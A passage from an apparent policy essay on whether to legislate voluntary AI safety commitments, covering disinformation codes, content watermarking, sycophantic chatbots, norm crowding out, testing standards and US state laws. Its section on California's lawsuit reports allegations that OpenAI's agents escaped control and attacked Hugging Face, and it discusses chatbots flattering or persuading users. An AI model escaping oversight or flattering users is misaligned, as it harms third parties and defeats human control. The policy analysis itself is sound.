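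No missed target triggered this conversion. The signatories had strengthened the code in 2022 with recognition in mind, and they stood to gain from that recognition. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce serious risks, including those to elections and public debate. The European Commission may now treat full adherence to the code as an appropriate way to reduce such risks, and these companies' annual independent audits must cover their commitments under the code.

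Joining the Code is still voluntary, and X was the notable exception among the major platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. X must meet the Act's general duties, but auditors can't assess it against the Code's commitments because it hasn't made them.

It is much harder to tell whether this conversion improved anything. The first reports since the change cover July to December 2025 and describe what the signatories say they are doing (Digital Watch, *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, 2026). A platform that removes more false posts may have become better at finding them, or there may be more of them to find. The number removed doesn't measure how many people were misled. Car makers and regulators could at least agree to measure emissions in grams, but there is no such agreement about what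 counts as disinformation, and the code took effect amid claims of censorship (Jahangir, *EU Disinformation Code Takes Effect Amid Censorship Claims and Trade Tensions*, 2025). Posner and Rasmusen warn that when government promotes a norm that people dispute, it may end up taking sides in a struggle between interest groups.

### Marks on AI-generated content

The promise to mark AI-generated pictures and sound is the clearest case of a 2023 commitment on diffuse harm that has since become law. California passed SB 942, its AI Transparency Act, in 2024. It later postponed the start to August 2026 to match the EU's timetable, according to the National Law Review, and then rewrote the law within weeks of its taking effect. The EU's duties come from Article 50 of its AI Act. In December 2026 they compare as follows:

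| | White House promise, 2023 | California's SB 942, as amended | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to mark | Companies that signed | Anyone whose generative system is open to the public in California | Any provider on the EU market |
| What they mark | Pictures and sound | Pictures, video and sound | Pictures, video, sound and text |
| Hidden mark | A watermark or similar tool | Required where technically feasible | Required where technically feasible |
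| Visible label | Left to the company | No longer required | Required from professional users who publish deepfakes and some texts |
| Penalty | None | $5,000 per violation per day | Up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover |

KALW's *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* (2026) reported the Californian penalty in August. The EU duties also began that month, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add hidden marks, as Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026) explains.

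Wang and colleagues found that companies had kept this promise better than most others. TikTok says it had labelled more than 3 billion videos before the EU rules took effect (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). A law therefore adds most where a company never signed or where the promise left some content out. In August 2026 Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The 2023 promise had not covered text, and the timing suggests that the EU's law prompted Anthropic's plan.

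California's changes fit the aggregate test surprisingly well. SB 942 originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. That threshold could catch a single large developer that does great harm, but it would miss small developers, who can do as much harm together and to whom people who want unmarked pictures can move. SB 1000, an amendment signed on 30 September, removed the threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It also dropped a duty to offer users a visible label. Developers must still provide a free tool that reads the hidden marks.

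Hidden marks have two weaknesses. First, a person who wants to deceive others can often remove them, especially from text. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), the mark in a text is a statistical pattern in word choice that practically disappears if someone rewrites the sentences a little, translates them into another language and back, or runs them through an open model on their own computer. Second, people can't see the marks. Ball complains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026) that a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

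Suppose unmarked AI pictures cost 100 million people $3 a year each in wasted time and bad decisions, or $300m in total. People who intend to deceive cause $200m of this, and they will remove the marks or use a tool that adds none. The other $100m comes from people who share pictures without meaning harm. If the law gets nine-tenths of their pictures marked, and half the viewers see a label because their platform reads the marks, the law prevents $45m of harm a year. It passes the test if it costs $30m a year, but not if it costs $60m. If only a quarter of viewers see a label, the benefit falls to $22.5m, and the law fails even at the lower cost. Marking may therefore be worth requiring only if platforms display what the marks contain. California will require large platforms to let users inspect this information from January 2027.

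The marks could also backfire, because once most AI pictures carry one, people may assume that a picture without one is real. If this made deliberate fakes 10% more harmful, it would add $20m to the loss and reduce the law's benefit from $45m to $25m, again less than its cost. Legislators would want to know how people respond to the marks before relying on them.

A duty to mark is easy to check, because a regulator can generate a picture and look for the mark, and each extra mark probably costs little. Conflicting rules would raise the cost. Hamit reports Google's warning that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a draft federal law would override parts of SB 942. On balance, marking seems a reasonable candidate for law. But regulators shouldn't judge it by the share of pictures that carry a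 mark, because that share could reach 100% without any fall in the number of people deceived, much as cars passed their laboratory tests without becoming cleaner on the road.

### Chatbots that flatter and persuade

A chatbot that flatters its users is a much harder case. It might praise a weak business plan or agree with a bad medical guess because people tend to prefer agreeable answers. Social sanctions are weak here, and customers may even reward the developer for the conduct that harms them. A developer that promised candid answers and kept its promise could lose users to a more flattering competitor.

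It is uncertain whether flattering answers do harm on balance, and how much. Suppose 100 million people each get $6 worth of pleasure a year from them, but lose $10 a year through the bad decisions that follow. The net loss is $400m a year. If the bad decisions cost each person only $5, users gain $100m overall, and a law that stopped the flattery would make them worse off. Reading a few embarrassing conversations would not show which figure is closer to the truth.

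Existing chatbot laws mostly avoid the problem. The EU requires a chatbot to tell people it is an AI system unless this is obvious. From January 2027, California will prohibit businesses with more than $500m in annual revenue from passing off a customer service chatbot as human, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). An inspector can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI, but most people who enjoy a chatbot's praise already know this. A rule against flattery would need a standard for how much praise an answer deserves, and a developer could meet a crude standard by making its chatbot rude.

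Persuasion raises the same difficulty, and its effect on who wins an election also has a threshold. Suppose half of all voters use one chatbot, and it persuades one in a hundred of them to change sides in the same direction. Only 0.5% of voters switch, but each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them moves by one percentage point. That changes the result only if the election is very close. Voters could not detect the effect from their own conversations, but the developer could by giving a random sample of users a more neutral version and comparing the two groups' opinions afterwards.

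The same experiment would work for flattery if it measured users' later decisions instead of their opinions. A duty to run such experiments and publish the results would be far easier to write and enforce than a ban on flattery or persuasion. The results would also show whether any loss is large enough to justify stricter rules.

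## What is lost by legislating, and by legislating too early

If a law required developers to run experiments on flattery, they would have to pay for the experiments, and the state would have to pay people to read the results. A legislature can estimate these costs, but it is harder to estimate how much the law might weaken the norm it is meant to support, an effect economists call *crowding out*.

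### A fine at the day-care centre

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. After twelve weeks they dropped the fine without explanation. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre each week:

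| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that the parents' contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic. The fine led parents to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after it was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they think a very large one would probably have stopped the lateness.

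A developer that breaks a safety promise today can't be sure how badly customers, staff and officials will react. If a statute sets a maximum fine of $20m, the developer's executives may start to treat $20m as the price of skipping a test.

But a French town had the opposite result. In 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to its 32 after-school centres, and late arrivals fell from about 159 a month to 96 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). The town had consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features, but the fine applied at every centre, so there was no control group, and nobody can tell which feature mattered most.

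Asnières also started with a stronger norm of punctuality. Parents there were late for about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with roughly 5% in Haifa before the fine. If fines always destroyed good habits, a fine could have done more damage in Asnières.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey. In their initial results, people expected to be late less if there was a fine, and the fine didn't change how they judged lateness morally. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than attendance records. Still, the three studies together suggest that crowding out is a risk of small, flat fines that seem to fully make up for the violation, not of penalties in general.

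### When a court makes it safe to deal with a cheat

A law can also weaken social sanctions without changing anyone's conscience. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) models traders who keep meeting new partners, any of whom may cheat. Without courts, a cheated trader can only warn others, and those who hear the warning refuse to deal with the cheat. Once a court can enforce the next deal, some who heard the warning will deal with him anyway, so he loses less business by cheating.

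The same could happen if customers stayed with a careless developer because they trusted a new regulator to control it. In the example of the developer that wants to skip the last six weeks of outside testing, the expected social sanction was $90m. Suppose a law reassures enough customers and staff to halve this to $45m. To outweigh the developer's $200m gain, the law must then add an expected penalty of more than $155m, rather than $110m. If the regulator catches the developer half the time, the fine has to exceed $310m instead of $220m.

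A weak law could be worse than none if the reassurance it provides weakens other sanctions. For example, if a developer faced an expected sanction of $90m for breaking its promise, a law with a $20m fine would add $10m to that sanction, but the reassurance would remove $45m, leaving $55m. A developer that stood to gain $75m by breaking its promise would have kept it before the law but would break it afterwards.

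Masten and Prüfer also find that community and court enforcement can complement each other. Communities tend to work best for low-value deals and courts for high-value ones, and the threat of losing business can make up for a court that often gets cases wrong. So a legislature can limit the damage by leaving small matters to norms. The law also has less of a social sanction to crowd out in AI. Traders in Masten and Prüfer's model refuse to deal with a cheat because he might cheat them next, but most of an AI developer's customers have little to fear from a system that endangers strangers.

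### Laws that strengthen a norm

Under some conditions, a law makes people care more about the harm they do. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, put 196 people in Quebec and Strasbourg into groups of four. In each round, a player could take a harmless action that earned 6 tokens or a harmful one that earned 14, 16, 20 or 22, depending on luck. The harmful action cost each of the other three players 4 tokens. The group therefore earned less from the harmful action than from the harmless one when the harmful action earned the player 14 or 16, and more when it earned 20 or 22.

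Some players faced no law. Others faced strict liability, or a negligence rule that made them pay only if the harm exceeded the gain. In some sessions the rule applied every time, and in others only half the time. Half the time was not often enough to deter a selfish player, because when the harmful action earned 14 tokens, he gained 8 more than he would have from the harmless one and expected to pay only 6 in damages.

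These are the shares of players who chose the harmful action when it earned 14 tokens:

| | Share choosing harm |
|---|---|
| No law | 88% |
| Negligence rule, enforced half the time | 54% |
| Strict liability, enforced half the time | 42% |
| Negligence rule, always enforced | 15% |
| Strict liability, always enforced | 10% |

Part of the drop under the weakly enforced rules is financial, because expected damages cut the gain from harm from 8 tokens to 2. Deffains and colleagues therefore estimated separately how much weight players gave to uncompensated losses. The weight was 28% with no law, 37% under negligence and 50% under strict liability. Under weak enforcement, a player who did harm gained 2 tokens on average and left the others with 6 tokens of uncompensated loss, so he would hold back only if he gave their loss a weight of more than a third. The estimated weight was below that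 threshold with no law and above it under both liability rules.

Strict liability also discouraged some harm that was worth doing. When the harmful action earned 20 tokens and the rule always applied, 83% of players chose it under strict liability and 94% under negligence. It is also uncertain whether strict liability increases people's concern for others more than negligence does. The difference between the two rules was no longer statistically significant once the estimates allowed for lasting differences between players. The theoretical paper *Social Norms and Legal Design* concludes that fault-based rules tend to make better use of people's concern for their image.

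The experiment's players decided alone and for small sums, whereas a company's executives decide together and answer to shareholders. Still, the experiment shows that even a badly enforced law need not crowd out concern for others. The effect on AI developers may depend partly on what people infer from a new law. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, analyse lawmakers who know something the public doesn't. A harsh penalty may reveal that the harm is serious, which makes people more willing to comply, or that most people misbehave, which makes the rest feel foolish for complying. They therefore recommend tougher law where it mainly signals the size of the harm, and softer law where it mainly signals how people behave. A legislature that raised penalties after confidential briefings on AI accidents could publish evidence of the danger with the law, so that engineers didn't take the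 penalties as a sign that all the other companies were cheating.

Whether people obey a law also depends heavily on how far it is from what they already do. France banned duelling in 1626 and executed officers for it, yet officers fought an estimated 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson, who give these figures in VoxEU, point out that the ban relied on participants and witnesses to report duels, which few wanted to do.

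*Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) finds that a law in strong conflict with prevailing norms may backfire. In its formal model, firms choose how to behave and then pair up with partners who can report them. A firm that is breaking the law won't report anyone, because that might attract an audit. If a law is so strict that most firms break it, few firms report others, and even more break it. The paper also finds that a law that tightens gradually can change the norms themselves. Acemoglu and Jackson's VoxEU article based on the model gives the example of smoking bans, which began in public places and later reached private offices.

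Regulators of AI would also depend on insiders, since an engineer or outside tester is likely to know about a skipped test long before an official does. Suppose most developers give outside testers two weeks. A law that immediately required twelve weeks would put nearly all of them in violation, and engineers might come to see breaking it as normal. A law that started at three weeks and rose each year would keep most developers compliant and willing to report those that weren't. If everyone broke a paperwork rule, people who knew about a developer's serious violation might stay silent to hide their own violations. But the danger may grow faster than a requirement that rises slowly.

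### Fixing a test before anyone knows what it measures

Many safety promises depend on a test of what a model can do, and such tests are still crude. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes the problem for biological weapons. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to build and release a weapon, half with the model's help and half without, but nobody could allow that. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive. So when he wrote, the usual test was much easier, such as a set of questions about biology.

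A model that does badly on the biology questions would probably be a poor adviser to a terrorist, but one that does well may be a good adviser or may only know a lot of biology. The test is therefore useful while models fail it but shows little once they pass. Anthropic's own tests had stopped giving a clear answer by May 2025. A statute that imposed heavy duties on every model above a certain score might work for a year or two and then apply to all new models, harmless or not.

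Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, of which two are dangerous. A test flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. A law makes developers hold back any flagged model until they have added safeguards, which costs them and their users $300m each time. On average the test flags 1.8 dangerous models and 5.4 harmless ones, so the law costs $2.16bn. If holding back a dangerous model prevents $1bn of expected harm, the benefit is $1.8bn, and the law does more harm than good. If the test still flagged 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of harmless ones, the cost would fall to $1.08bn and the same law would have a net benefit of $720m a year.

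A bad test in a company's own framework also wastes money, but the company can replace it next month. Once a test is in a statute, developers build their procedures around it and testing firms rely on it for income. Developers may also train their models to pass it, much as car makers learned to do well in laboratory tests. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires environmental reviews. Full reviews can take more than four or five years, and he argues that they have delayed clean energy projects and so harmed the environment. The Act mostly regulates procedure, so even rules that only require companies to study and report can become a burden if nobody revises them.

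### Promises that companies stop making

A law may require developers to keep whatever promises they make in their own safety frameworks. This avoids writing a bad test into the statute, but it gives developers a reason to promise less.

Suppose a promise to give outside testers six weeks wins a developer $30m of business from cautious customers. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have to break the promise, and that the backlash would cost it $50m. Its expected loss is $10m, so it gains $20m by promising. If a law adds a $200m fine for breaking the promise, the expected loss rises to $50m, and the developer would lose $20m by promising. It will then say nothing, or say only that it "aims" to give testers six weeks, and the public loses a promise that the developer had an 80% chance of keeping. But if the developer expected to break the promise for convenience rather than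 out of necessity, the fine might make it keep the promise instead.

Safety frameworks have become less binding in places since 2025, as we would expect from this reasoning. In the clearest cases, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and a clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. OpenAI's first framework, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, had allowed deployment only of models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards.

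But this is weak evidence that fear of enforcement caused the change. Both companies justified the changes by what their rivals might do. Hedged wording also predates the recent changes. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would stop work on it "or implement additional protocols", which could mean more testing. And the signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that companies "should" act, although the accord had no legal penalties. Better evidence would come from comparing how frameworks changed at developers that had just become legally bound by them with how they changed at developers that had not.

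If the law only holds developers to their own frameworks, they can escape a duty by leaving it out. A legislature can largely avoid this problem by deciding what every framework must contain. It could also punish a developer less for announcing in advance that it will miss a commitment than for hiding that it missed one. Developers could still drop promises that go beyond the legal minimum, and a legislature might do best to let customers and staff enforce those.

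### Whether to wait

If a good test may exist in a year or two, a legislature has a reason to wait for it. Suppose a law would require six weeks of outside testing, as in the earlier example, and there is a 50% chance that the test works. If it does, the law prevents an unoffset loss of $700m a year and costs $150m to run, a net gain of $550m. If it doesn't, the law still costs $150m and holds up a useful model for nothing, at a cost of $300m, so society loses $450m a year. Suppose also that one year of trials would show whether the test works. Over ten years, the average results are:

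| | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent law now | $50m | $450m | $500m |
| Wait a year, then decide | $0 | $2,475m | $2,475m |
| Pass a law now and decide again after a year | $50m | $2,475m | $2,525m |

Waiting is far better than passing a permanent law, even though the permanent law is worth having on average. But passing a law that the legislature will actually reconsider is slightly better than waiting. So the value of waiting comes mostly from the difficulty of repealing a bad law, and much less from uncertainty about whether the test works. If the test had less than a 45% chance of working, waiting would be the best of the three options.

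The table assumes that somebody runs the trials during the year of waiting. If nobody does, the legislature will face the same choice a year later, having prevented no harm in the meantime. The table also assumes that the legislature can still act after a year. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known, and that control has become expensive and slow by the time they are. Customers will have built their businesses around AI models, and developers will have more money for lobbying. In the example, though, waiting is better than a permanent law as long as the chance of passing the law later is above about 20%.

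Existing law makes it less harmful to delay new legislation on some problems. Wildeford notes that American officials fined a political consultant $6m under a 1991 statute on automated calls after he used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting. Legislatures can also learn from disasters, as Wildeford says Pennsylvania did when it passed its first dam safety law after a collapse killed 78 people in 1911. But a later fine or law does not help with a catastrophe, where one year of exposure to the risk may outweigh everything the legislature could learn by waiting.

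### Legislating in stages

Karnofsky proposes that companies try out the rules first, through *if-then commitments* like those in most safety frameworks. Under such a commitment, a company whose model has a dangerous capability must hold the model back until certain safeguards are ready. In his example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person might have a college education, six months and $50,000, but no relevant expertise. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice, and would have to store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

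People who disagree about when the danger will come can still agree on such a rule. Those who expect it soon would get safeguards soon, and those who think it will never come would expect to pay for little more than tests. In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments. He suggested a year or two of voluntary trials, then industry standards and outside audits, and said laws could perhaps follow after two years or so, which would be about now.

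The trial has not produced the results its supporters hoped for. Anthropic, one of the first companies to try such commitments, concluded that some of the safeguards were unattainable and that it could not tell from its tests whether a model was dangerous. If Congress had copied Anthropic's 2023 policy into law, it might have had to choose between stopping development for years and not enforcing the statute. That is a good reason to have held the trial. But Anthropic was judging its own trial, and a company that found a rule merely expensive might also call it unworkable. Karnofsky himself wrote that the law should eventually be stricter than the rules companies choose for themselves.

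Wildeford describes a longer sequence, in which single companies adopt policies, groups of companies make commitments to governments, and the methods that work become best practice. Legislators then make best practice compulsory if too few companies follow it, and can add requirements if best practice isn't enough. Best practice can have some legal force before that, because courts often look at what similar companies do when they decide whether a company was negligent. American aviation took this route over decades, and Wildeford doubts there will be as much time with AI.

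The sequence also favours cheap precautions. A practice becomes standard when many companies choose it, and companies are least likely to choose expensive precautions that mainly protect strangers. For example, Wang and colleagues found hardly any public evidence of programmes to detect insider threats. A legislature that waited for such programmes to become best practice could wait indefinitely, and would leave out the duties for which the case for law is strongest.

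A *sunset clause*, under which a law expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, comes close to the last row of the table. It avoids the difficulty of repeal, since a bad law lapses if legislators do nothing. But a good law lapses too, and its opponents only have to block the renewal vote. Laws that may soon expire also discourage investment. A testing firm that needs five years of fees to pay for a laboratory won't build one under a law that may last for two. The legislature could instead require a review by a fixed date but keep the law in force until it votes to change it. That seems better for laws on catastrophic harm, where a gap could be disastrous, while expiry suits a duty whose benefits are small or doubtful.

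A legislature can also pass a law now with duties that begin only when a model reaches a set level of capability. If no model ever reaches it, the law costs little beyond testing. Legislators can also settle the duties before they know which company will have to obey them first, so there may be less lobbying. But the law relies on a test to show when a model has reached the level, and a developer close to it has a reason not to test thoroughly. Safeguards also take time to build. If protecting model weights takes two years and the law gives no earlier warning, the developer will have to stop work for two years or break the law. The duties therefore need to begin in steps, with planning and outside tests required well before the model is dangerous.

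### Signs that a practice is ready for law

Legislators can look for several signs that a practice is mature enough to require:

- More than one developer has kept to it for a major release, including at least one that was in a hurry, so its real cost is known.
- Two independent teams that test the same model usually reach the same conclusion.
- The result says something about harm. For instance, models that score as dangerous give novices more help in controlled laboratory studies than models that score as safe.
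- Many developers already follow the practice, but not all. Bénabou and Tirole find that incentives should generally be strongest where compliance and non-compliance are both common, because social pressure is weakest there.
- Engineers and testers would think a violation serious enough to report.
- It would still make sense for models much more capable than today's. Karnofsky thinks strong security for model weights would help against many different dangers, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

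Few practices will show all of these signs. A legislature should require more of them when the law would demand more or be harder to undo. A law that makes developers report test results, and that legislators will review in two years, needs fewer signs than a permanent ban on releasing models above a certain score. The fourth sign matters least where the potential harm is catastrophic, because developers may all have neglected a precaution that mainly protects other people.

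## The legal forms a commitment can take

A practice that shows only some of those signs may still suit a light form of law, because a legislature can make a promise binding to different degrees. For example, if a developer promises to give outside testers six weeks with each new model, the law could punish the developer only for lying about the six weeks. It could instead make the developer publish and follow a testing plan, and send an auditor to check. It could go further and require adequate testing whatever the developer had promised, or let an official stop the release. The table lists the forms from lightest to heaviest.

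| Legal form | What the developer must do | Who acts if it doesn't | Failure of social sanctions that the form addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | Tell the truth about its safety work | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Customers can't check what a developer tells them |
| Negligence law | Take reasonable care | People the developer has harmed | Strangers have no business to withdraw |
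| Framework law (California, New York) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State officials | Silent developers escape blame |
| Audit law (Illinois) | Let an outsider check its work | State officials | Developers judge themselves |
| Code tied to a statute (EU) | Follow the code or show compliance another way | European Commission | Developers can refuse to promise anything |
| Duty of care (proposed) | Take reasonable steps to prevent severe harm | US Department of Commerce | Promises can be too weak |
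| Power to stop a model (proposed) | Halt when ordered | Department of Commerce, in one draft through a judge | Other penalties may come too late |

### Holding a company to its own words

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment has sometimes also deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. Suppose a developer advertises that every model gets six weeks of outside testing, gives its newest model only two, and wins a hospital's business partly because of the claim. The Commission could act against the developer without any new statute on AI.

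The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as Keith reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The investigation concerns allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency can use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. When it confirmed the investigation, the FTC did not say whether it had found any violation.

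These investigations can end in civil penalties, but for a first offence of this general kind, the FTC usually must first order the company to stop and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order.

Deception law protects third parties poorly, for much the same reason that reputation does. A developer that lied about testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons can argue that the lie made no difference to a hospital that wanted the model to summarise patients' notes. The ban on unfair practices reaches further. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. But the FTC would still have to persuade a court that people harmed by a model they never used count as consumers.

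California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

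OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not yet ruled.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community. The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on what the company said, but the nuisance claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never made a promise. Nuisance law can therefore protect strangers in a way that deception law alone can't.

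California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the conduct. Taking away the profits removes the gain from defecting, but only from developers that get caught. In the example where a developer gains $200m by cutting its tests short, a 50% chance of losing that gain adds $100m to the $90m expected social sanction. The expected loss is then $190m, so the developer would still cut the tests short. The state is also seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. At the maximum penalty, 80 incidents would come to $200,000, and a million misled customers to $2.5bn.

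Even a subpoena may not produce much information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered one with little more than published material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

Other states are using the courts too. Eight attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, Engadget reports. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the company's work on frontier models unless it has outside oversight and meets other conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If he succeeds, OpenAI will be under a court order to have something like the outside review that Illinois requires by statute.

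### Voluntary standards in negligence cases

A court can give a voluntary standard some legal force after someone has suffered harm. Industry practice is evidence of whether a company took reasonable care. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc cites a South Carolina court that called such evidence "often highly probative" and a federal court in Florida that admitted advisory guidelines as evidence but did not treat them as conclusive. If most developers give outside testers six weeks, a victim's lawyer can ask why the defendant gave them two, even if it never promised more.

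Meeting the industry's standard helps a company avoid punitive damages but doesn't guarantee it. Fryc notes exceptions for a manufacturer that had resisted safer designs to save money, and for a company that knew of a remaining risk and failed to warn anyone. A developer that followed every common practice could therefore face punitive damages if its own tests had revealed a danger that those practices did not address.

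Texas's AI law gives a defence to developers that comply with a recognised risk management framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This encourages companies to adopt a framework, but a lax framework also protects careless developers. A more basic problem with negligence suits is that they come after the harm, and a developer that had caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage.

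### A duty to publish a framework and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to make public disclosures about safety. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

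The two laws resemble what companies had already promised. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary texts, including the Seoul commitments, and finds four duties in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks they find. The legislators' main addition is that an official can punish a developer that doesn't do these things. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation. In New York, the maximum is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

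Such fines alone would do little to deter the developer that stands to gain $200m. With a 50% chance of catching it, California would have to prove more than 220 separate violations at $1m each to deter it. The information the laws produce may matter more. Compulsory disclosure could deter this developer without any fine if it made exposure likely enough and if customers and staff cared about what they learned.

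SB 53 also improves on ordinary deception law. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a developer is following its framework, and the state doesn't have to show that a customer relied on them. California and New York both require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and by deadlines that depend on severity in California. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but CSIS found no such protection in RAISE. This omission is significant because an engineer may be the only person outside management who knows that a developer has departed from its framework.

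The weakness of these laws is that each company still writes its own rules. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. One promises six weeks of outside testing in its framework, and the other promises "appropriate" testing. If both release their models after two weeks of testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A legislature can reduce this problem by listing the subjects a framework must cover. California, for example, requires developers to disclose how far they follow national and international standards. But a developer can still set itself a low standard on a subject it is required to cover.

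The developer also interprets its own framework. If the framework requires extra safeguards for a model with "advanced" hacking skills, the developer is the first to judge whether a new model's skills are advanced. ARI cites allegations that developers reinterpreted their own safety requirements over the past year. A developer that finds its framework too demanding can also revise it. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, but the reasons don't have to convince anyone. ARI objects that no American law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks.

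News reports from September to early December 2026 mention no charge or penalty under SB 53, and New York can't penalise anyone under RAISE until it takes effect. That doesn't show that developers are complying, because an attorney general can investigate for months before announcing anything. California built its case against OpenAI on much older laws, possibly because an order to give up profits, or to change how a company tests its models, would do more than a $1m fine. Another possible reason is that the older laws can cover careless conduct that the company's framework never mentioned.

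### An outside auditor

An auditor can see what customers can't, including how long a test lasted and what the developer did with the results. But legislators have found it hard to pass a requirement for outside evaluation. New York's first version of RAISE included one, but the sponsors removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislature added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now only require developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. In 2026, Illinois approved SB 315, which requires outside evaluation. A bill in Michigan would do the same, but CSIS doesn't expect it to pass soon.

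The opposition may be weakening. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena in September that both the large developers and safety advocates supported outside auditing.

Auditing makes it harder for a developer to claim falsely that it is following its framework but, like the audits in the 2026 accord, doesn't improve a weak framework.

The auditor's incentives are a separate problem, since a developer that hires its auditor can also replace it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would license independent verification organisations and let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than a legislature could rewrite a test.

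The threat of losing its licence disciplines an auditor more when it has more clients. Suppose an auditor earns $10m a year from each of three developers. If it reports honestly on a careless client, it loses that client and $10m. If it covers up for the client and the agency finds out, it loses its licence and all $30m. Honest reporting is more profitable if the chance of discovery is above one in three. An auditor with a single client loses $10m by reporting honestly and only risks losing the same $10m by covering up, so the threat to its licence can never make honesty more profitable. Many auditors could be in that position, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit.

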